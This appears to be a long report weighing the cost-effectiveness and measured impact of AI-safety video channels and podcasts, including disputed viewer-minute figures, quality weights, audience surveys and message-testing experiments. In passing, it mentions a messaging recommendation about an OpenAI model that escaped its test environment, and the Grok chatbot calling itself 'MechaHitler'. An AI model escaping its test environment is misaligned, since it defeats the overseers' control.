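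Rational Animations had more views than any other channel and roughly 120 million viewer-minutes, almost four times as many as the script counted for Miles's channel. It ranked eighth because Abramovitch divided those minutes by its costs of about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels had spent together. At that cost, the studio would have needed about 1.5 billion viewer-minutes to match AI in Context.

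Rational Animations' videos cost roughly as much as the top channel's. 80,000 Hours spent $126,000 on its AI in Context video, while a Rational Animations video cost roughly $93,000 to $186,000 in 2024. But the AI in Context video had about 4.5 million views by the time of the ranking, whereas Rational Animations had spread its money over several years of videos, only some of which passed a million views. Chen had expected cheap, low-effort videos to be the best value, and took the result for AI in Context as evidence against this.

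The total for Rational Animations also mixes AI safety with other subjects. The script counted every video on a channel, so unless Abramovitch removed some by hand, the minutes include the old Game of Life clip. Counting only videos about AI would reduce the minutes, but also the cost.

Mox didn't explain its figure of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. It is close to the simple average of the ten channels, about 140, which gives Trazzi's $24,000 project the same weight as a $4.4 million studio. For the seven channels with known costs, dividing total minutes by total cost gives only about 65 to 75 viewer-minutes per dollar, because so much of the money went to Rational Animations. This is a better estimate of what the average dollar bought.

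### Weighting the minutes

A minute of a careful explanation watched by a computer science student may be worth more to a funder than a minute of a vague one watched by somebody who is half asleep. Abramovitch therefore multiplied the viewer-minutes by three weights to get quality-adjusted viewer-minutes, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × length × watch share × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is a weight for the importance of the audience. A random person from anywhere in the world has a weight of 1, and most audiences should fall between 1 and 10. Abramovitch suggested that an audience of only the US president might deserve as much as a billion. He gave every channel at least 2 because their viewers have internet access, free time and some interest in the subject.

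Qf, the fidelity of the message, is how well a video gets an important idea across. Abramovitch set the average Miles video at 1. If you would give up four minutes of somebody watching another video to have them watch one minute of Miles, that video has a Qf of 0.25. No other channel got more than 0.5.

Qm rates, from −1 to 1, how closely a video's message matches what the funder wants people to hear. Suppose a funder most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and thinks a call to pause AI development is half as valuable. A video calling for a pause then has a Qm of 0.5, and a video urging everyone to build AI as fast as possible has a Qm of −1.

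Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' audience a weight of 4. Miles's other two weights were both 1, so his 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar became about 379 QAVM per dollar. Rational Animations' 28 viewer-minutes per dollar became about 112 after the audience weight, and at most 56 after a fidelity weight of 0.5 or less. Weighting therefore raised Miles's figure from about 13% above the studio's to more than six times the studio's.

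Almost all of that gap therefore comes from Abramovitch's judgement. A funder who gave both channels the same weights would see hardly any difference between them. If a funder disagreed with Abramovitch only about Miles's audience and treated the two channels' messages as equally good, Rational Animations would rank above Miles at any audience weight for him below about 3.5.

The weights also bring Miles much closer to *Cognitive Revolution*. The podcast had more than seven times his raw minutes per dollar, but its combined weight was about 2.4, so it had only about one and a half times his weighted minutes per dollar. Other parts of the ranking depend less on the weights. Rational Animations was eighth with or without them, and to match AI in Context it would need a combined weight about twelve times as large as that channel's.

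Austin and Abramovitch concluded that a dollar spent on a good channel bought about 150 to 300 QAVM, "or about 2.5-5 hours". The conversion to hours is wrong because QAVM are weighted minutes. One minute of Miles's videos counts as 12 QAVM, so 300 QAVM from his channel is 25 minutes of viewing. The range looks closer to the better channels' raw minutes per dollar than to their weighted scores.

Chen was more confident in the ranking than in what one QAVM is worth. He thought that measuring audiences against a random person in the world might inflate every score, and that a random American or online video viewer might be a better baseline. He also wished they had asked some grantmakers what they would pay for one QAVM. Abramovitch invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own weights.

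### Why Miles's audience got a 12

The high weight for Miles came largely from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people questions such as who their favourite AI safety creator was or which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everybody named Miles first, and three people told Abramovitch they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Abramovitch later said Miles's weights should perhaps be far higher.

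Trazzi thought the poll mostly reflected that Miles was the first AI safety YouTuber and one of the few to show his face. Rational Animations is a team, so people may be less likely to think of it when asked to name a YouTuber. Trazzi agreed that Miles had influenced many people, but thought an audience weight three times the studio's was too much. Another reader, Nick Laing, also thought that 12 might be too high and that Abramovitch had underrated Rational Animations.

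Abramovitch replied that many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile and are young people who enjoy technical problems, which is the audience people in the field most want. He pointed out that trading firms pay a lot to advertise on mathematics channels with fairly modest view counts because they want to hire their viewers. He also used income as a rough guide: average income in the United States is about seven times the world average, so an ordinary American audience might already deserve a 7. He thought 12 was low for an audience as technical as Miles's.

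The argument from Computerphile is better than the poll. About 46 of the people Abramovitch asked were at Mox or a regular social event called Taco Tuesday, and the other four worked in AI safety. He accepted that this favoured people in San Francisco and in the field. Even a perfect poll of AI safety researchers would show only that they know Miles. Qa is supposed to measure the importance of his average viewer, and most of his viewers could be people who will never work on AI, even if every researcher has watched him.

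The poll also determined who was ranked. Chen wanted to include the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, whose audience includes heads of state and company leaders. Abramovitch thought that few of Patel's episodes were about AI safety, and nobody in the poll had named him. One reader, Jamie Harris, couldn't see why this was a reason to leave Patel out, since giving his message a low weight would have accounted for it.

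### What Miles's viewing cost

Miles's score depends at least as much on what counts as his cost. Abramovitch assumed $100,000 a year for about ten years, which gave the $1 million total that Miles disputed. Chen explained that the estimate was meant to include what Miles could have earned elsewhere while he was paying for his own videos.

The table uses that figure, Miles's total grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and three counts of his minutes: the script's estimate, his own channel's actual total, and that total plus the minutes from Computerphile videos he was willing to link to his funding.

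| Viewer-minutes | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar | With an audience weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (script) | $1,000,000 (assumed) | 32 | 379 |
| 31.6 million (script) | $302,575 (LTFF grants) | 104 | 1,253 |
| 46.4 million (Miles's channel data) | $1,000,000 (assumed) | 46 | 557 |
| 46.4 million (Miles's channel data) | $302,575 (LTFF grants) | 153 | 1,840 |
| 121.2 million (with Computerphile) | $302,575 (LTFF grants) | 401 | 4,808 |

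Miles calculated that the ranking had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. The lower figure corresponds roughly to the last row, and the higher one also counts his earliest Computerphile videos. But the last row counts all those minutes and leaves out the work of Computerphile's own makers, Miles's income from patrons, and his unpaid work. Caleb Parikh pointed out an error in the other direction, that not all of the LTFF's money had paid for videos.

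The $302,575 is the right cost for working out how much viewing came with each LTFF dollar, but judging whether making videos was a good use of Miles's working life means including his unpaid years. Including them is also fairer when comparing him with Rational Animations, because the studio's grants paid for nearly everybody's time. With those years included, Miles's actual channel data give 46 viewer-minutes per dollar, compared with the studio's 28. This comparison may still favour him a little, because the studio's figure relies on the 33% assumption, which turned out to be too low for Miles.

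### Comparing the channels with advertising

A score of 28 or 350 is hard to judge on its own, so Austin and Abramovitch compared the channels with three ways of simply buying attention.

| Method | Assumptions | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Pay people to watch | World average income of about $12,000 a year, or $6 an hour | 10 |
| Promote a video on YouTube | $0.03 for a view of about 15 seconds | About 8 |
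| Super Bowl advertisement | $8 million for 30 seconds, with 120 million American viewers | About 8 |

The arithmetic is right, although the exact answer for the Super Bowl is 7.5. None of the three includes the cost of making the video or advertisement. Even Rational Animations got about three times as many raw minutes per dollar as these methods, and AI in Context got at least 35 times as many. The two lowest channels got only about twice as many.

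For the weighted comparison, Abramovitch multiplied the Super Bowl figure by 3 because the viewers are mostly American, which gave 24 QAVM per dollar. His argument from income would have justified multiplying by 7, for about 53, which is close to the most that Rational Animations could have scored with his weights. But he didn't apply a fidelity weight to the advertisement. A 30-second advertisement can't explain much about AI, and at a fidelity of 0.1 it would score about 5 QAVM per dollar, even with the multiplier of 7.

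The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public mainly through newspapers and magazines, calculated that traditional media yielded 254 minutes per dollar before any weighting. He assumed that people spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. His figure would put articles third in the table of channels, just above *Cognitive Revolution*. He warned that his reader numbers might be too high because they came mostly from circulation figures, and many people who buy a newspaper won't read a given article in it.

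### Trazzi's corrections

Trazzi raised the most detailed objections. The ranking listed his TikTok clips at 18 minutes of viewing per dollar, but he calculated 389. He called both figures quality-adjusted, but they are almost certainly raw, because he later compared the same 18 with a raw score of 160.

The biggest problem was the number of minutes viewed. Abramovitch had only view counts, so he used the clips' average length to estimate viewing time and got about 430,000 minutes. Trazzi's data showed about 4.15 million minutes between 15 June and 10 September. Abramovitch said he had asked for viewer-minutes and received views. Trazzi replied that TikTok provides no easy total, that he had been away from his computer, and that Abramovitch hadn't followed up before publishing the same day. Trazzi had also offered to help if Abramovitch and Chen delayed publication. Chen answered that they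 had very little time for the project and preferred to publish early and take corrections in public.

They also disagreed about cost. Trazzi had completed four weeks on his Manifund grant at $2,000 a week, so he counted $8,000. Abramovitch had used $24,000 and now thought it should be $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks. Abramovitch explained that he had counted everybody's unpaid time because otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. This is a good reason, and Trazzi said he was happy for Abramovitch to use $26,000.

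Using Trazzi's figure for minutes and Abramovitch's for cost, the clips got 160 viewer-minutes per dollar. That would move them from the bottom of the table to about fifth place, and it undermines the study's conclusion that short videos are poor value, at least when value is measured by raw minutes.

The two men still disagreed widely about the weights. Abramovitch gave the clips a combined weight of about 0.1, because he thought TikTok had a worse audience and that extracts from other people's podcasts didn't convey a message well. Trazzi proposed 3 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for message, which multiply to about 1. He pointed out that 88% of his viewers were over 25, that a third were American, and that clips longer than a minute accounted for most of the viewing time. He had first set fidelity at 0.9, but halved it after the AI researcher Neel Nanda objected that most people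 on TikTok are idly scrolling.

Abramovitch's figures, 18 minutes per dollar and a weight of 0.1, give the clips the lowest score, 1.8 QAVM per dollar. Trazzi's figures, 389 minutes per dollar and a weight of 1, give the highest, 389. The two scores for the same clips differ by a factor of more than 200. Even if everyone agreed on the minutes and the cost, the weights would still leave roughly a tenfold difference.

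Trazzi's case for his YouTube channel was stronger. Abramovitch gave it a combined weight of 0.2, one-sixtieth of Miles's, even though its second most popular video was an interview with Miles. *Cognitive Revolution*, which had republished one of Trazzi's interviews, got a weight twelve times as high. Trazzi suggested 2.7. Nanda, who had been doubtful about TikTok, agreed that 0.2 seemed unreasonable, because people who find such a specialised channel are probably already interested in AI safety. Abramovitch kept his weights. He said he had not been biased against Trazzi and that many creators had wanted him to use methods that would improve their scores.

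### Podcasts and bought views

Trazzi also thought the ranking overrated podcasts. People watched about 40% of one of his good 12-minute videos, but only about 12% of his most popular podcast episodes. If other podcasts are similar, the 33% assumption would make their minutes almost three times too high. Abramovitch replied that he had started working out a different share for each length of video, but stopped when creators began sending real data. That answers the objection for *Cognitive Revolution*, whose creators sent its YouTube figures, but not for podcasts whose creators never replied.

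The Future of Life Institute hadn't replied either, and its score had a more serious problem. Trazzi noticed that the 17 million views were for the institute's whole channel, while the $500,000 cost seemed to cover only the podcast. Around 12 million of those views came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, which probably had large budgets of their own. The podcast had about 1 million views. Counting only those would reduce the score from 35 views per dollar to 2, lower than any other channel in the table except Doom Debates. Abramovitch confirmed that he had counted the whole channel and agreed that the figure was very uncertain.

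Some podcasts also pay YouTube to show their episodes to more people. Trazzi suspected this of an episode that had 20,000 views but only 50 likes, which he estimated was 20 to 40 times fewer likes per view than normal. He argued that if a channel buys most of its views, its score mostly reflects the price of advertising. Abramovitch saw no problem with promotion, because the channel's costs include it and it reaches some people who would never have found the video otherwise. Chen suggested that perhaps more creators should buy ads. Nanda doubted that viewers who hadn't chosen a video would be as valuable as those who had, and Chen agreed that they should get a lower weight.

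Bought views can inflate a channel's viewer-minutes more when those minutes are estimated, and only real watch-time data can prevent this. At the study's price, $0.03 buys a view of about 15 seconds, or roughly 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. But if the video is an hour-long podcast and the script applies a 33% watch rate to every view, the same view counts as 20 minutes. The podcast then appears to get more than 650 viewer-minutes per dollar, nearly twice as many as the best channel in the table.

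### Is a long video worth more?

Counting minutes favours long videos unless people stop watching them early. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, even though the hour-long video would have more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). He argued that a video's most important points usually come first, and that the study rated short videos poorly because it measured viewer-minutes.

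Abramovitch wasn't sure which of Kaufman's options he preferred, but was fairly sure he would choose the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. That would be 300 to 360 million viewer-minutes, compared with 200 million for the short one, which implies that he valued a minute of the long video at roughly 55% to 65% of a minute of the short one. He considered this close enough to equal for a first attempt. He also doubted that anyone takes action because of a video under a minute long.

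Advertising prices partly support both sides. Spartz earned about $7 per thousand views from a 40-minute video and $4 from a 10-minute one, so the longer video earned more per view but less than half as much per minute of its length. Kaufman seems to be right about videos of these two lengths. But Spartz also said that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a very short video, and that makers of short videos have little influence over what their viewers do.

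Counting views instead of minutes changes the top of the table more than the bottom. Trazzi's clips move to first place, with six times as many views per dollar as AI in Context. Miles, Rational Animations and Doom Debates remain among the lowest four. Dickens also combined views and minutes in two ways, and those three ranked lowest in both.

There may be no single right unit, because the videos have different aims. Chen listed three: introducing people to the subject, persuading them to act on it, and informing people who already work in the field. He thought short videos were relatively good at introducing the subject and worse at the other two. A few days later Trazzi proposed comparing only channels that do similar work and asking which kind is in short supply. He also suggested replacing minutes with views, then multiplying by the share of viewers who do what the video asks and by weights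 for neglectedness and originality.

Trazzi's formula would be better for a video that asks people to write to a politician, because someone can count the letters, but an introduction to AI safety that asks viewers for nothing would score zero however many people it interested in the subject. Trazzi recognised that a video might be only the first step in a career change that takes years, which is a version of the same problem.

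### The next dollar

The ranking divides a channel's total results by its total cost. A funder needs to know what one more grant would add, which Austin and Abramovitch acknowledged is a different calculation. Miles's old videos will keep getting views whether or not anybody pays him again. A new grant to Rational Animations might buy more than 28 viewer-minutes per dollar, because earlier grants have already paid to build its team and audience. It might also buy fewer, if the channel has already covered its most popular subjects.

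Shapira argued that past averages are unfair to new channels, whose creators spend money early in the hope of a large audience later. He said a company such as Nvidia would also have looked like a poor investment in its first year. Abramovitch left out future growth because many creators had asked him to include it, and each would have had a plausible argument that their own channel was about to grow quickly. He thought funders should make small grants first and give more to whatever worked. He did advise them to consider growth rates when deciding whom to support.

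The ranking can also overrate new channels. AI in Context reached the top of the table with one major video, and Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours correctly warned at the time that its next one would probably do less well. According to 80,000 Hours, the first video eventually cost $0.11 per hour of viewing, including staff time, and the second cost $0.39, which is about 545 and 154 viewer-minutes per dollar. The first video's score rose from 350 because its views roughly doubled after the ranking. Together the two videos come to about 345 viewer-minutes per dollar, so the channel's original score has held up well, though partly by luck.

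The ranking also has survivorship bias. Harris pointed out that anyone judging whether to fund video in general would have to count the channels that collapsed or never found an audience. Should We Studio, which lost Open Philanthropy's support, may be an example, though it covered effective altruism, not AI. Including failures would lower the average return, perhaps by a lot, since a few successes account for so much of the viewing.

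On 27 September, after publication, Abramovitch added *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd about television writers and superintelligent AI, to the unweighted results. A reader had estimated that its 507,000 views came to about 4.56 million viewer-minutes, or 228 per dollar if the film cost $20,000, the amount it won as a prize. The published text still lists 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million for Miles, despite his corrections.

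An economics student at Berkeley asked for $14,800 through Manifund to base the weights on firmer evidence. The student planned to hold eight viewing sessions with ten people each, and to observe how much they understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three trained raters would score transcripts and comments, and four experts would check the scoring rules. A study of eighty people at one university couldn't settle how much the average viewer of each channel matters, but it could show whether a minute of Miles's videos teaches people at least twice as much as a minute of anyone else's. Abramovitch had decided that it did by watching the videos himself and discussing them with Chen and others.

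## Did the videos change what viewers thought or did?

No known published experiment has tested how videos by Robert Miles, Rational Animations or 80,000 Hours' AI in Context affect viewers. The available evidence is less direct and consists of figures from the channels, surveys of people who already work in AI safety, and tests of other people's videos and messages.

Funders hope that viewers will understand the videos, change their opinions and act, and each of these effects needs its own evidence. A viewer who has understood a video can explain, for example, why a capable AI agent might pursue the wrong goal. To measure understanding, a researcher would have to question viewers about the content, preferably some weeks later, and compare their answers with those of similar people who hadn't watched. A change of opinion is easier to measure, because the researcher only has to ask how likely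 or serious people think the danger is. Actions such as donating or changing careers leave records, but they are rare and may come years after the video.

Matt Reardon's main objection to the first AI in Context video was that it didn't make an argument. If he is right, some viewers may have come away more worried without being able to explain why.

### What 80,000 Hours knows about its viewers

80,000 Hours' review of the first two AI in Context videos gives the most detailed results published by any of these channels. One video retells AI 2027, a written scenario about where rapid AI progress could lead. The other is about the time Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The last two rows of the table use 80,000 Hours' estimate that an hour of viewing is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour reading its website.

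| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per adjusted hour, at 1/3 | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Cost per adjusted hour, at 1/300 | $33 | $117 |

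Staff time accounts for about $110,000 of each total. 80,000 Hours counted roughly 450 hours for the first video and assumed the same for the second, or about $240 an hour. Austin and Abramovitch's total for the first video was smaller because they used a lower figure for staff time.

80,000 Hours gave a wide range because video viewers are much less likely than website readers to be the people it wants to reach and probably pay less attention, but are also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours without the video. The 1.4 million hours people spent on the first video are worth about 467,000 hours of reading at the top of the range and fewer than 5,000 at the bottom.

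80,000 Hours says that even the bottom of the range compares well with other programmes it considers worthwhile, but the review doesn't give those programmes' costs, and the range itself is based on judgement rather than measurement. The claim may still be true, since $33 is not much for an hour of serious reading by somebody choosing a career. However, an hour of reading is only a step towards 80,000 Hours' goal of getting people to do useful work.

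The review has no figures for clicks or sign-ups after the videos. Chana Messinger, who leads the video work, wrote that the team didn't have good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed behaviour. The team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but wasn't sure what. When a reader asked what the team was trying to achieve, Messinger replied that it had no "end metric" yet and so didn't know how much impact it was having. She called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to have an answer within a quarter or two.

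80,000 Hours recorded only small actions by viewers. The first video gained about one subscriber for every 45 views, and 97.3% of the people who rated it liked it. Subscribers presumably want more videos, but they may already have been worried about AI. People who stop watching after two minutes seldom leave a rating.

The first video would not need to change many people's careers to justify its cost. If it led ten people into useful careers they wouldn't otherwise have chosen, it cost $16,000 per person. But ten people among 8.9 million views wouldn't be detectable in the channel's statistics, so someone would have to find them another way.

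80,000 Hours gets much of its money from the same funder as Rational Animations. Asya Bergal, who now works on capacity building at Coefficient Giving, named 80,000 Hours among her team's biggest grantees in a discussion published with *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal didn't say how much went to 80,000 Hours or whether any of it was for video.

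### What people in the field remember

Another approach is to ask people who already work on AI safety what brought them to the field. Open Philanthropy has done this twice, in surveys that also covered people working on other long-term risks.

Bergal and Zabel cited the 2020 survey, of people with especially promising careers, in their call for outreach projects. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and paid $200 to each of the 217 who answered. Many spent about three hours on it. One instruction was "Tell us about how you first learned about EA/EA-adjacent ideas", where EA stands for effective altruism. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, sorted the replies by hand. Personal contact was the most common answer, and only about 2% of respondents mentioned podcasts. In his discussion of Open Philanthropy's results, Rose mentions books, blogs, school classes and a TED talk, but no YouTube channel.

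The dates explain much of this. Half of the respondents had encountered the ideas by 2015, two years before Miles opened his own channel and six years before Rational Animations started, so the survey was too early to provide much evidence about either channel.

Open Philanthropy also asked respondents to choose the four factors that had most increased their "expected positive impact" on the world, and to rate 34 named organisations, works and meeting places. It published only the ten highest scores on each measure because, by its own account, Rose and Zabel feared that low scores would make some projects look worse than the evidence justified. A video channel could therefore have modestly affected many respondents without appearing in the published results.

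The 2023 survey is more relevant because it mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when Miles's videos were already getting more than 100,000 views. Open Philanthropy asked 329 people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current career. Bergal reports that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Miles, Rational Animations and YouTube are not on the published list, which goes down to influences that five people named. If the list is complete down to that point, no more than four people, or about 1%, named any one of the three.

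That is a poor result for the channels, though not as bad as it looks. Someone could discover AI safety through Miles at 17, join a university group at 19 and put the group in their top four because it found them a job. Habryka's guess that Miles had introduced more than 15% of newcomers to the field could be right even if hardly any of them listed him. Bergal also warns that the sample came partly from organisations that run groups and courses. Respondents may have tended to name projects that Open Philanthropy funded, because Open Philanthropy was asking.

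Another survey suggests otherwise. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, asked people what help they needed. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, one of the people who ran it estimated, based on when the answers arrived, that half of the respondents had come from Miles's audience. This doesn't show that Miles first interested these people in AI safety, but it is some evidence that his audience includes many people who will act on a request.

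Surveys of the wider effective altruism movement show that a popular programme can bring people in quickly. Rethink Priorities found that 15.2% of people who got involved in 2020 had first heard of effective altruism through a podcast. It attributed 59% of those cases to the host Sam Harris, who therefore accounted for about 9% of that year's newcomers. In *EA Survey 2022*, by contrast, the most common first source was somebody the respondent knew, at 22.6%. Another 13.5% had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours, and 13.1% from something they had read, such as a book or blog post. Neither survey is specifically about AI safety, and Harris already had a large audience before he took up the subject.

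These surveys all leave out people who never joined or soon left. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose calls the 2020 data primarily "success stories". Suppose a video attracts 20 future researchers but convinces another 40 talented viewers that AI safety is science fiction. A survey of researchers would count the 20 but not the 40, so the video would look like a success. The survey would also credit the video with any of the 20 who would have become researchers anyway.

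People may also misremember what influenced them. When discussing answers about the best age to hear these ideas, Rose noted that respondents may remember their earlier views as closer to their present ones than they were. Someone who now works on AI safety might remember a video as a turning point because it fits the story of their career, or forget it because they watched it alone and met their future colleagues a year later.

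Individual stories can still be informative when the person explains what would have happened otherwise. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles. If all three would otherwise have done something much less useful, the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $100,000 for each career, even if Miles influenced nobody else. That would be a good result for many funders, but nobody has published the three people's accounts in enough detail to check what they would have done without him.

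### Tests on viewers

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory tested whether videos and articles about AI risk change people's minds. Otto (2023) summarises the results in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each group answered questions, watched or read one item, and then answered again. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

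The videos had a larger effect than the articles. The videos were a compilation of warnings by Elon Musk, one by the entertainer PewDiePie and a CNN report, so the result can't be credited to any of the funded channels. They also differ greatly from an 18-minute explanation by Miles or an animated story. Fifty viewers per video is too few to work out why one does better than another.

Georgiadis had no control group, so she couldn't separate the effect of the item from the effect of asking the same question twice. After watching a warning about AI, participants can easily guess how their answers are supposed to change. She also didn't survey them again later. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, which would leave a rise of three to four percentage points. Peter Wildeford added that people on Prolific, the recruitment site she used, are more liberal and educated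 than the general public.

A more recent test had the same weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, close to the change Georgiadis found. The mean is probably the better guide, because a median can jump when many people choose round numbers. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. Everyone in the audience had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, a much larger commitment than most YouTube viewers make.

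Larger experiments have tested text. Researchers at the University of Zurich showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, with some groups seeing headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others seeing headlines about present harms. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by an Oxford master's student, compared emotional appeals about AI risk among 1,200 Americans. Both designs are stronger than a simple before-and-after test because they compare people who saw different messages. But a headline takes only a few seconds to read, so its effect is a poor guide to the effect of a long video.

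In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction, the channels' main subject, mobilise the general public less than warnings about harms to daily life, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women rated messages with a dial as they listened. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems, then discussing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ending with catastrophe. Focus groups measure immediate reactions, so they don't show whether people later think or vote differently.

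These results matter more for a channel that wants viewers to contact politicians than for one that wants to recruit researchers. A message that has little effect on most people could still appeal to the technically minded young people Miles wanted to reach.

A better test of videos would look like *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), an experiment registered at Cornell University. The researchers planned to randomly assign 1,500 people to watch one of three videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make workers more productive, and the third, for the control group, covers an unrelated idea in economics. Participants then answer questions to check that they understood the video, give their views on the economy and AI regulation, and can opt in to learning new skills. The registration, dated June 2026, includes no results.

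A researcher could do the same with a Miles video, a Rational Animations video and an unrelated video of similar length. With 500 people in each group, the study would have a good chance of detecting a shift in opinion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Surveying the participants again after three months would show how much of the shift lasted.

Effects on careers would be much harder to test this way. Suppose one person in a thousand would apply for an AI safety course anyway, and a video doubles that to two. A researcher would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Recruiting only computer science students would be cheaper because they are more likely to apply, but the result would cover only them.

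### What would have happened without the grant

Even a perfect experiment on viewers would measure only a video's effect. To estimate the grant's effect, a funder also needs to know whether the video would have been made without the money, whether its viewers would have found something similar, and whether they would have changed their minds anyway.

Most of Rational Animations' recent videos probably depended on grants, but Miles might have made some of his with money from patrons alone. A funder could investigate this by comparing how many videos were later made by applicants who narrowly won a grant and by those who narrowly missed one. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected most of its applicants in 2023, so it must have had suitable records, but probably too few of its applicants made videos for a precise answer.

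Viewers can often find another video on the same subject. 80,000 Hours thinks the subject of its first video, AI 2027, was probably a major reason for its success, because videos about AI 2027 seem to do well for everybody. The BBC World Service's video was an unusual hit for the BBC, and the YouTuber Mithuna got about eight times her normal audience with hers. Without the AI in Context video, some of its 8.9 million views might have gone to one of the others. Those viewers would have heard about the same scenario, though perhaps with a different explanation and no link to 80,000 Hours.

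Public awareness of AI risk was rising in any case. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and has counted those who mention AI as aware of the risk. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the result of one survey of 300 people, and the share had reached 34% by the Observatory's later update. A channel that surveyed its subscribers at the beginning and end of that period would probably find that they had become more worried, even if its videos had no effect.

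Other campaigns make it still harder to isolate one channel's effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a campaign to sponsor social media posts about AI risk and work with well-known creators such as Hank Green. It also reported on an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Green separately urged his own followers to watch the MechaHitler video. A student who applies for an AI safety course may have seen content from all of these sources, along with a lot of ordinary news, and is unlikely to know which one led them to apply.

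80,000 Hours already uses YouTube's tool for comparing titles and thumbnails, which shows which version attracts more viewers but not what they think afterwards. A funder could learn more about a video's effect by paying YouTube to promote it in fifty randomly chosen cities, leaving fifty similar cities alone, and comparing how many people from each group apply for a course or visit a careers site. At the $0.03 per view that Austin and Abramovitch used, a million extra views would cost about $30,000. The result would apply mainly to people who watch because of an advertisement, who may be less interested than those who find the video themselves.

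## How did the channels tell viewers who had paid?

Open Philanthropy published the amount, date and purpose of its known grants to Rational Animations, but few viewers of the studio's videos would think to look for those records. A channel can put an acknowledgement where viewers will notice it. The clearest known acknowledgement from either of the two main channels thanks the campaign group ControlAI, not Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

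Where a channel acknowledges a funder affects how many viewers see or hear it. A spoken notice reaches everybody still watching when it plays, but many people leave early. On average, viewers watched about a third of 80,000 Hours' first two AI in Context videos. YouTube hides most of a long description until the viewer clicks on it, and the channel can edit the text later. A credit on a website, a Patreon page or a forum reaches only the people who go there.

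### Rational Animations and Robert Miles

Near the end of the May 2025 video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI, the narrator thanks "our friends at ControlAI" for making the video possible. The script in *RA x ControlAI video* continues, "It's because of their support that you can watch it now!" The narrator then says the subject has always been important to the studio and asks viewers to visit ControlAI's website and join its movement.

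Viewers who got that far therefore heard about ControlAI's support just before the request to join. They didn't hear whether the support was money or how much it was worth. The narration also leaves out ControlAI's role in writing and revising the script, though the studio described that role to forum readers when it announced the video.

Open Philanthropy's two-year grant for animation was still running at the time, but the script doesn't mention it. The script of the January 2025 video on goal misgeneralisation doesn't name a funder either. Either video may have credited Open Philanthropy on screen or in its description.

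Writer reposted "most of" the pinned comment from the earlier video *The Power of Intelligence*, and that comment was also in the video's description. The reposted text names no funder. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the essay used as the script, explains why powerful AI could be dangerous, and links to more of his essays.

In January 2024, the studio released a video about how OpenAI researchers accidentally flipped a minus sign and trained the language model GPT-2 to be as obscene as possible. Lifeboat Foundation's *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (2024) reproduces part of the video's description. That part lists sources, including one of Miles's videos, followed by a heading for Patreon, channel membership and the tipping site Ko-fi. The copy ends after the Patreon link, so the original could have credited Open Philanthropy below it.

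Less is known about what Miles told his viewers about his funding. In his 2021 interview with Clearer Thinking, he credited Patreon and the LTFF with letting him aim for quality. The host called this "the Patreon model", though by then the LTFF had given Miles $99,000. Podcast listeners heard about the fund, but the interview doesn't show whether viewers of his own channel did.

The table uses three labels for missing acknowledgements. "None in the script" means that the full published script names no funder. "None found" means that the available part of a description names no funder, but the rest might. "Not established" means there is no evidence either way.

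| Channel and funding period | Video or interview | Where | Funder named | Wording | Amount or period given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations, after the 2021 grants | *The Power of Intelligence*, first half of 2023 | Most of the pinned comment and description | None found | None found | None found |
| Rational Animations, after the May 2023 grant | GPT-2 video, January 2024 | Part of the description | None found | Patreon link | None found |
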